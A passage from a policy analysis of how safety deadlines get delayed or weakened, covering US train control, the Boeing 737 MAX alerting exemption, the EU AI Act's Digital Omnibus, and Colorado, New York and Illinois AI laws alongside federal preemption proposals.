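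The Philadelphia crash happened more than seven months before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause it. But in December 2017, an Amtrak train took a 30-mile-an-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80 and derailed, killing three people. Federal investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the crash. Two months later, a collision in South Carolina killed two Amtrak employees while the line's signals were switched off so that crews could install train control. Keeping the 2015 deadline might have prevented the DuPont deaths, but most railroads could not have met it, so Congress would have had to stop their trains or let them run illegally.

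### Boeing's crew-alerting exemption

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down while the pilots faced several alarms at once. In December 2020 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from approving any new airliner design after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit alerts distinguished warnings from less urgent messages and helped the crew decide what to deal with first.

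Boeing had not yet won approval for two new versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and neither had such a system. Without an extension, Boeing would have had to redesign the alerts and go through a long new approval process, according to Business Traveller's *Congress extends deadline for Boeing's Max programme* (2022). American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline* (2022) says that the company had more than 1,000 orders for the two and had reportedly threatened to cancel both versions.

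Boeing also argued that differing alerts would be unsafe, because airlines move pilots between versions of the 737, and a pilot used to one set of alerts might react wrongly to another in an emergency. This concern is reasonable, but it only supports giving every MAX the same alerts. Congress could have achieved that by requiring the modern system on all of them, though at a much higher cost.

Congress granted the relief a few days before the deadline. Boeing had lobbied for months, and congressional leaders attached the relief to a bill that funded the whole government (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*). A member could vote against the relief only by voting against the entire $1.7 trillion package. The relief was an amendment with no end date, although news reports called it a waiver or an extension. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the alerting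 requirement does not apply to any design that a manufacturer submitted before 27 December 2020.

In return, Boeing has to pay for two improvements to every MAX, including those already flying. One checks the type of sensor that failed in both crashes against a calculated value. The other lets pilots silence stall and overspeed alarms, which can be false. The 2020 deadline had applied only to new designs, so Congress asked for more here than it had before. Boeing's lobbying is well documented, but it is unclear whether it left the public less safe. Pilots of the two new versions won't have the help a modern system would give them with other kinds of failure, but pilots of the older versions gain two protections.

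One weakness of the bargain was that Congress tied the deadlines for the safety improvements to the FAA's approval of the MAX 10 instead of setting dates. New aircraft must have the improvements one year after that approval, and aircraft in service must have them after three years. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so the improvements are due in October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those in service (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Airlines can therefore fly older aircraft without them for almost seven years after Congress decided they were necessary. If Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, the requirement would never have taken effect. In *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the FAA undertook to check that operators upgrade American-registered aircraft on time.

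### What makes a delay end

The railroads finished mainly because they had to make progress to earn more time. A railroad could get the last two years of the extension only after installing its equipment, and by then it had paid most of the cost and had little to gain from further delay. An exempted coke plant only has to keep meeting the earlier limits, so when its exemption runs out, it may be no closer to complying and can give the same reason for a renewal.

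Renewals can make a temporary exemption last a very long time. Suppose the president renews a two-year exemption with probability *r* each time it expires. Its expected length is then

2 ÷ (1 − *r*) years

which is four years if *r* is 0.5, but 20 years if *r* is 0.9. Making a plant install equipment during the exemption should lower *r*, because its owner can no longer claim that the technology is unavailable.

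The type of duty probably matters too. Firms have a more lasting reason to resist recurring duties, such as blowout preventer tests and leak checks, than duties that are mostly one-off purchases, such as train control and cockpit upgrades. These four well-known cases fit that pattern but are too few to establish it.

It also matters whether the officials granting relief still want the rule. Congress gave the railroads more time but kept the requirement, and GAO kept reporting how far behind the railroads were. BSEE was preparing to loosen its drilling rule while it granted waivers, and the EPA was reconsidering its air rules when it invited companies to apply for exemptions. If an agency weakens a rule before an exemption expires, the exempted firm never has to meet the strict version. The exemption also makes it more likely that the rule will be weakened, because firms that have not yet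 bought the equipment save its full cost if the agency drops the requirement.

When a government postpones a deadline, as the European Union has done for duties in its AI Act, firms may not use the extra time to prepare. Almost seven years after the railroads' first deadline became law, GAO found that most of them would miss it.

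## What did the EU change in its AI Act before the main duties applied?

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It also softened several other duties, added new bans and gave the EU's own AI regulator more power. Large technology companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards that firms needed were also late, so it is unclear how much of the change resulted from lobbying.

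### What the 2024 Act required

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. From the same day, it required firms that provide or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough, a duty known as AI literacy.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban on high-risk systems. Some of these are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must reduce its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and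 on 2 August 2027 for the Annex I products.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The omnibus did not change the duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models, or the computing threshold that helps determine which models that duty covers. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had described industry attempts to raise that threshold.

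### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a programme to cut the cost of regulation. The omnibus then needed approval from the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that the Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions.

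Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the Annex I products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The table compares the 2024 Act and the Commission's proposal with the final text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026).

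| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | From 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
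| AI literacy | Firms must ensure it | Governments and the Commission promote it | Firms must take measures to support it |
| Public registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required, with fewer details |
| Sensitive personal data for correcting bias | High-risk providers, if strictly necessary | All AI systems, if necessary | All AI systems, if strictly necessary |
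| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

### Later dates and more exempt systems

The Commission's proposal left firms unsure when the high-risk duties would start. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a guide by the law firm William Fry, advised clients to keep preparing because nobody knew when the Commission would declare the standards ready or whether the proposal would pass. Parliament and the Council removed this uncertainty by fixing the dates.

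Fixed dates are stricter than some companies wanted. Telecoms groups, for example, had asked for the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. But Parliament and the Council chose the latest dates possible under the Commission's proposal. If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, hiring systems would have had to comply from 1 September under that proposal. The final law gives their providers until December. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these two fixed dates.

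The delay also has a lasting effect because the 2024 Act already exempted high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The later start gives firms more time to put systems on the market under this exemption. The omnibus also makes clear that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same type and model are exempt too.

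Suppose a company launches a hiring tool in October 2027. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk duties from its first day on sale. Under the new dates, the company can still sell it to new employers in 2030 without meeting them, as long as it has not significantly changed the design. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for systems sold to private firms.

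Companies update software often, so many of these exemptions may be short. But a significant change would make all the duties apply, so a provider has a reason to call its updates minor and may even put off an update that would make the system safer.

The EU also did not ask firms to do anything in return for the extra time, whereas American railroads had to install their equipment to earn the last two years of their extension. The omnibus gives most of the preparatory work to the Commission, which has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first duties begin.

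### Softer duties for firms

The amendment weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. Firms had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer whose short course teaches staff little would probably have breached the old duty but might meet the new one. One online guide to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, overlooks this change when it claims that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission had wanted to free firms from the literacy duty altogether.

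The Commission expected most of the savings to come from the change to the AI literacy duty. Niestadt reports the Commission's estimate that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including €222.75 million from AI literacy. That total assumes that the delay to the high-risk duties would save €204 million, the top of a range that starts at €68 million. With the bottom of the range, the total would be about €294 million. Firms will presumably save less under the final law, because it keeps part of the literacy duty.

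The omnibus also gave smaller firms some relief. The 2024 Act let small and medium-sized firms (fewer than 250 employees) use simplified technical documentation, and the omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small mid-caps now face the lower of the two, so the maximum for a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million falls from €15 million to €3 million. The lower limit does not apply to the banned practices. These changes do little for Google or Meta, and the Commission expected the relief for mid-caps to save only €2.5 million a year.

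Manufacturers won a larger change that was not in the Commission's proposal. On 12 March 2026, several business organizations asked Parliament and the Council to let existing product laws govern AI in the products they already covered. The final law does this for machinery, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, and these must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Whether the change weakens protection will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

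### New bans and a stronger regulator

Parliament and the Council added the two new bans themselves. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both apply to providers whose systems are intended to make such material, and to providers who could reasonably foresee that their systems would make it and did not put adequate safeguards in place. The preamble cites the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024 as the reason. Here legislators learned about a danger and tightened the Act in response, as one would hope if revision were partly a matter of learning.

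The AI Office, a part of the Commission, also gained powers. The Commission had proposed to put it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The final law also covers systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. It leaves some areas, such as law enforcement and AI in regulated products, to national authorities.

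The law also lets AI Office inspectors enter a firm's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to AI systems, though they need a court's permission where national law requires it. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the firm's average daily turnover for each day it refuses. A company with a worldwide turnover of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, could owe up to €10 million a day.

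These powers were partly transferred from national authorities, which already had similar ones over many of the same systems. A central office may be better able to recruit specialists who can examine a large developer's systems, but it also leaves the developer with one regulator to win over instead of many. A national authority that suspects a breach by a firm the AI Office supervises can only ask the Office to act, and may wait four months to learn whether it will. The law requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but sets no budget or number of staff.

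### The late standards and the missing impact assessment

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justify the delay mainly by the lack of harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure it. A provider that follows the standard can presume it has met the requirement. Without a standard, the provider has to decide for itself what is enough and risk a regulator disagreeing. Many governments had also been late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act.

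This is a serious argument for delay, and people outside the industry accepted it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body whose members include trade unions and employers, supported matching the deadlines to the standards. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, also thought a delay was reasonable.

But this argument about readiness does not show that the duties themselves were wrong. Governments and the Commission had caused part of the problem, since they were responsible for the missing authorities and some of the missing guidance. Firms can also comply with the Act without using a standard. Some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, seem to depend less on standards, so the EU might have been able to postpone only the duties that could not work without them.

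An impact assessment could have compared these options, but the Commission did not make one for the omnibus, arguing that its amendments were technical. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. It had a choice here, because it could have chosen a shorter delay or kept the literacy duty. In September 2025 Parliament had urged the Commission to assess the impact of every legislative proposal, and the European Ombudsman has criticized similar shortcuts on other omnibus laws.

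The Commission published a working document with its estimates of savings, in which it acknowledged that complying with the Act could cost more than its original assessment had predicted. That is relevant new evidence for a revision. But without a matching estimate of the harm high-risk systems might do during the delay, nobody can say whether the savings are worth it.

The Commission also consulted quickly. Its call for evidence on the omnibus ran for four weeks and closed on 14 October 2025, 36 days before it published the proposal. Businesses asked for the high-risk duties to apply later, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. The Commission also mentions earlier consultations, including a panel of small firms and a "reality check" in which participants described their experience of applying the Act.

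### Did lobbying shape the omnibus?

The most detailed case that technology companies shaped the changes is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics. It compares the Commission's proposals with what technology companies and their trade associations had asked for. It covers eight changes, three to the AI Act and five to data protection and privacy law. Seven of the eight closely matched the industry's positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026).

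All three AI Act changes were among the matches. The trade association DigitalEurope had asked for the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after the standards came out. It also wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems. Google had asked for every AI provider to be allowed to use sensitive data to correct bias, which the 2024 Act allowed only for high-risk systems.

The companies made their demands before the Commission's text appeared, so the comparison is consistent with industry influence. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not count the demands that the Commission turned down, such as Meta's request to pause the whole Act. A match is also weaker evidence of influence when the Commission had another reason for the change, as it did with the delay.

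Their comparison stops at the Commission's proposal. In the final law, the industry did less well on the same three changes:

- It got the delay, with final dates that apply even if the standards are late again.
- Parliament and the Council restored registration. Providers that judge their own system not to be high-risk must still enter it in a public database, although they no longer have to summarize their reasons there.
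- All AI providers may use sensitive data to correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary. The Commission had proposed a looser test.

The Council agreed with most of the Commission's proposal, but its resistance was important in keeping the registration requirement. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed dropping it, as had consumer and doctors' organizations. Without registration, nobody outside a company would have known to check its decision that a system was not high-risk. The CCIA also wanted the transition period for marking AI-generated content to be six months longer than the Commission proposed, but the final law made it two months shorter than the proposal.

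Campaign groups also point to the industry's access to officials. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Von der Leyen follows industry-dictated shadow roadmap* describes a joint declaration by a coalition that includes Corporate Europe Observatory. The coalition reported that 69% of the meetings held by Commissioners' personal advisers were with business (40% with individual companies and 29% with business groups). The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) cites another Corporate Europe Observatory count, covering the 13 Commissioners involved in the wider simplification programme in 2025. They held 84% of their meetings with business groups and 7.8% with civil society organizations. Valdis Dombrovskis, one of the 13, held 182 of his 184 meetings with business.

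Neither count separates out meetings about the AI Act. A Commissioner who wants to cut the cost of rules will naturally talk to the firms that pay it, but one who hears almost only from those firms will learn much more about what a duty costs than about the harm it prevents. The omnibus came with estimates of only the costs. The digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying the EU across all digital laws in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

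The industry complained that the omnibus was too small. "Efforts to simplify digital and tech rules cannot stop here," said the CCIA, as quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*. The complaint is poor evidence that the industry lacked influence, because a lobby group has a reason to ask for more whatever it has received. The demands that Parliament and the Council rejected are better evidence of that.

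### Was it capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test needs a statement of the public interest, which is usually hard to settle for an amendment. The omnibus, however, keeps the 2024 Act's aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and according to its preamble, the changes do not reduce that protection. One can therefore judge the omnibus by an aim that EU lawmakers accepted.

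The new bans moved policy towards that aim. The weaker literacy duty probably moved it away, though perhaps not far, since nobody has measured how much people learned because of the original duty. The delay is harder to judge. Enforcing the duties in August 2026 without standards or regulators might have protected few people at a high cost. But that is a reason to delay only until the standards are ready. It does not explain why systems launched during the delay should be exempt afterwards, so the exemption is difficult to defend as a correction.

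It is well documented that the industry wanted the delay and lobbied for it, but it is unclear how much the lobbying contributed. Even without it, the Commission had a strong reason to act because the standards were late, and the approaching deadline put pressure on Parliament and the Council. Lobbying may have affected the details more than the decision to delay. Testing this would require the Commission's internal drafts, particularly any that considered a shorter delay or a narrower exemption.

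The proposal to drop registration is the part of the omnibus that comes closest to corrosive capture. Trade associations asked for the change, the Commission proposed it, and the delay in the standards did not justify it. But the final rule kept most of its protection, and capture remains unproven for the omnibus as a whole.

Coffee attributes Europe's slower rollback of financial rules to the fact that no single party controls the EU. His explanation fits what happened to registration quite well, because Parliament and the Council reversed a change that the Commission had proposed. It fits the delay less well, because the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk duties before they took effect. Few firms had finished paying to comply by then, so few had a reason to defend the original date.

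### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, no authority could have enforced the high-risk duties because they had not begun. The two new bans and the marking duty for older systems started only on 2 December. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, including the firms' names and any fines, so outsiders will be able to see how often it uses its new powers.

If the standards are still not ready in late 2027, firms can make the same argument for a delay that they made in 2025. But the Commission cannot grant one by itself, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again.

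## What has happened to American state AI laws after they were signed?

Colorado, like the EU, changed its main AI law before companies had to obey it. Its legislature passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026. New York weakened its AI safety law as a condition of the governor's signature. Illinois has since adopted a stricter one, but Congress is considering bills that would override much of the states' AI legislation.

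### Colorado's first law and its postponement

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the developers of these systems and the businesses that use them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", such as by race or sex. These duties were to start on 1 February 2026.

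Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law reluctantly in May 2024, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026). He said at the time that the law created a "complex compliance regime" and that the legislature should amend it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

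Colorado's legislature failed to agree on amendments to the AI law in its 2025 regular session. Governor Polis then put the law on the agenda of an August special session, called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* describes four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. When negotiations failed, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the 2024 law's main sponsor, proposed changing only the start date, to 30 June 2026. Both chambers passed his bill, still titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", within two days, according to Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

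People disagreed about whether the delay was a victory for the industry. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued that lobbying had given the industry another session in which to weaken or repeal the law. Business Law Today said the delay was not a victory for big technology companies, because the law remained in place. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 law, withdrew her support for the delay and said that those companies did not want compromise or "any liability" (Clark Hill). Oduro's warning proved correct, but that does not show how much of what followed was due to lobbying.

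### The working group and the lawsuit

In October 2025 Polis set up a working group of business representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. The group worked out of the public eye, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). In March 2026 it agreed unanimously on a replacement for the law, although Titone said the members had attached "many caveats" to their votes (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

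A month earlier, the software company Palantir had decided to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and some people blamed the 2024 law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department had never intervened in a case against a state AI law before, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

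The judge suspended enforcement without having to decide whether these arguments were right, because Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose job was to enforce the law, joined xAI in asking for the suspension. He did so because the legislature was expected to replace the law. The court's order also covers the replacement. Weiser may not act on any violation that happens before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the 14 days after that ruling. The lawsuit therefore delayed enforcement further without a vote in the legislature.

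### What the replacement requires

The replacement, SB 26-189, became law in under two weeks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the Senate accepted the House's changes on 12 May, again by 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May. It repealed the 2024 provisions about six weeks before they were due to apply, and its own duties start on 1 January 2027.

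The table compares the main duties, using the legislature's summaries and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme, impact assessment and annual review | Required of deployers | Dropped |
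| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Telling people before using the system | Required | Required |
| Explaining a decision that goes against someone | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review of such a decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Both laws leave enforcement to the attorney general. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated.

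The 2026 law dropped most of the duties that could reveal discrimination across a group. Suppose a large landlord's screening software rejects 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of equally reliable applicants from another. Under the 2024 law, the landlord's impact assessment or annual review should have revealed the gap. Under the 2026 law, a rejected applicant can find out what part the software played, correct her data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But she sees only her own case, and the law does not require anyone to compare the two groups. She can still sue for discrimination if she finds evidence elsewhere.

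The new law is broader in one respect. It covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision, so Arnold & Porter warn that it may apply to conventional scoring tools that a definition of AI would not cover.

### Was Colorado's replacement a correction?

Rodriguez also sponsored the 2026 bill, but he criticized it as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". He told a Senate committee that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy, Westword (2026) reports.

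Adam Fox, a consumer advocate in the working group, supported the bill at the same hearing. He said that all sides had made concessions and warned legislators not to upset the balance. Loren Furman, the president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, also supported it. Fox's support suggests that the bill offered consumers something of value. It is weaker evidence that he preferred the bill to the 2024 law, because the legislature could not expect that law to work as written. The attorney general had already agreed not to enforce it, and the federal government was challenging it in court.

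The change moved policy in the industry's direction and probably away from the 2024 law's purpose of preventing discrimination. Defenders of the change could reply that the old duties would have cost a lot and prevented little. But no company ever had to comply with those duties, so neither side could point to experience. The agency in the battery example, by contrast, had two years of detector records before it changed the rule.

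Lobbying very likely contributed to the change, but the evidence is mixed and does not prove capture. Polis had wanted amendments since the day he signed the law, and Rodriguez blamed the Trump administration's approach to AI as well as the industry's money. The industry also lost on one point. The working group's draft would have given companies up to 90 days to fix violations, and this provision had no end date. Rodriguez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and the bill shortened the period and gave the provision an end date.

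### The fight over Colorado's detailed rules

The 2026 law left the detailed rules to the attorney general's department, which gave both sides another chance to change what the law requires. The department published a proposal in August and a revised draft in October, and received hundreds of comments, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

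Much of the dispute was about when software "materially influences" a decision, because the main duties apply only if it does. The October draft presumed material influence if the decision-maker had looked at the software's output and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this test confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is fair, but without some presumption, a business could always say that its staff had decided for themselves, and a rejected applicant could rarely prove otherwise.

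The Chamber also wanted the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after publication. The consumer groups EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stricter rules, arguing that the draft left deployers too many ways to avoid responsibility.

The department adopted the rules on 19 November. A company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable will have to support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law is still due to start on 1 January 2027. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the rules were adopted, to ask the court to block the law. If xAI does so, the duties may begin while the attorney general still cannot enforce them.

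### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Unlike Colorado's law, it covers only large developers of the most advanced models. The version that passed required them to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

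Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to a chapter amendment, a follow-up act that changes a newly signed law. Hochul had asked for the changes, and technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill. The amendment made much of the text similar to California's SB 53, a disclosure law for the same kind of developer. It also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. According to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the law takes effect in January 2027.

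Hochul's main reason was that two large states should have similar rules, so that developers would not have to prepare different documents for each. But the goal of similar rules does not determine which state's law to copy, and New York could have kept the stricter duties and used California's wording for the rest. The amendment was closer to a last stage of adoption than to a revision based on experience, because a governor can demand such changes before she signs. The sponsors still had little bargaining power at that stage, because Hochul could have vetoed the bill.

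### Illinois and the wider pattern

In July 2026 Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. Like the New York and California laws, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. From 2028 they must also pay for an independent audit every year, which the other two states do not require (National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026)).

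Illinois's SB 315 shows that states are not only retreating from AI regulation. But because it is a new law, it does not show that a state will keep or strengthen an AI law it already has. Developers also have more than a year to oppose the audits it requires, which are a recurring cost, before the first ones are due.

Arnold & Porter lists several other states that have scaled back or blocked AI legislation, but only some of these cases concern laws already in force. Utah narrowed its AI disclosure law in 2025, a year after passing it, while Texas softened its bill before adoption and Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill. Connecticut passed a new law in 2026 that, among other things, protects employees of advanced AI developers when they report dangers.

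### Preemption as revision from above

Congress can use preemption to change what all these laws require without any state legislature voting again. If it sets a minimum standard, states can still demand more, but if it sets a maximum, stricter state duties become unenforceable even though they stay on the books.

The most complete override under discussion in 2026 was a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. They predicted that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

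The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would replace state duties with federal ones for developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from setting their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting, but would leave their rules protecting minors in place. This would override the core of the New York and Illinois laws, including the Illinois audits if Congress acted before 2028.

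*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Her version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The narrower override would let states keep or add stricter duties, but it would also remove the bill's main benefit to developers.

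Federal agencies can try to override state laws too. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. The FTC suggested that even Colorado's narrower law may conflict with the FTC Act, because liability for discrimination could push developers to alter their models' outputs. A court might disagree, but until one does, companies have an argument for ignoring parts of the state law.

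### Anthropic's draft bill

In autumn 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sent a draft federal safety law to a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

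The bill would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could request a block, and a federal judge in Washington would have to grant it. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

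Critics thought that states would give up too much for this. The newsletter thezvi collected their objections. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that the draft bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does. It appeared to stop state courts from halting a dangerous model, while the federal government would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, judged the bill by a standard Anthropic had set in June, when it said that Congress should override state laws only with a regime at least as strong as the one the company was then proposing. Bores thought that the bill fell short of that standard, and in places short of existing state law.

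Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, was less hostile. He found the bill "pretty reasonable" and in some ways better than the FRONTIER Act, such as in the access it gave auditors to information. But it gave the government much less power to write rules or order an emergency shutdown. The one respectable reason he saw for this was that a president could abuse such powers against a company he disliked. He also objected that the government would not license the auditors, who might compete by offering developers the least demanding audit.

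Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had long advocated into legislative language for discussion, and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said, as quoted in thezvi, that the override should be narrow and made in exchange for a national policy "generally stronger and broader" than state laws could provide. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. He said the risk threshold came from California law, and that a court could also halt a model that a company was using only internally. He promised clearer wording on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

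Much of this is a better answer to the charge of bad faith than to the charge that the draft is weak. Cimino conceded that the draft could be improved, and critics can fairly ask why a company would offer a weak version to legislators who usually bargain down from the first offer. But he also noted that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a law that limits neither state nor federal regulation. Insisting on a federal law that only sets minimum standards and leaves states free to go further might therefore lose the votes needed to pass any federal law, and most states have no such law of their own.

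### The case for one national standard

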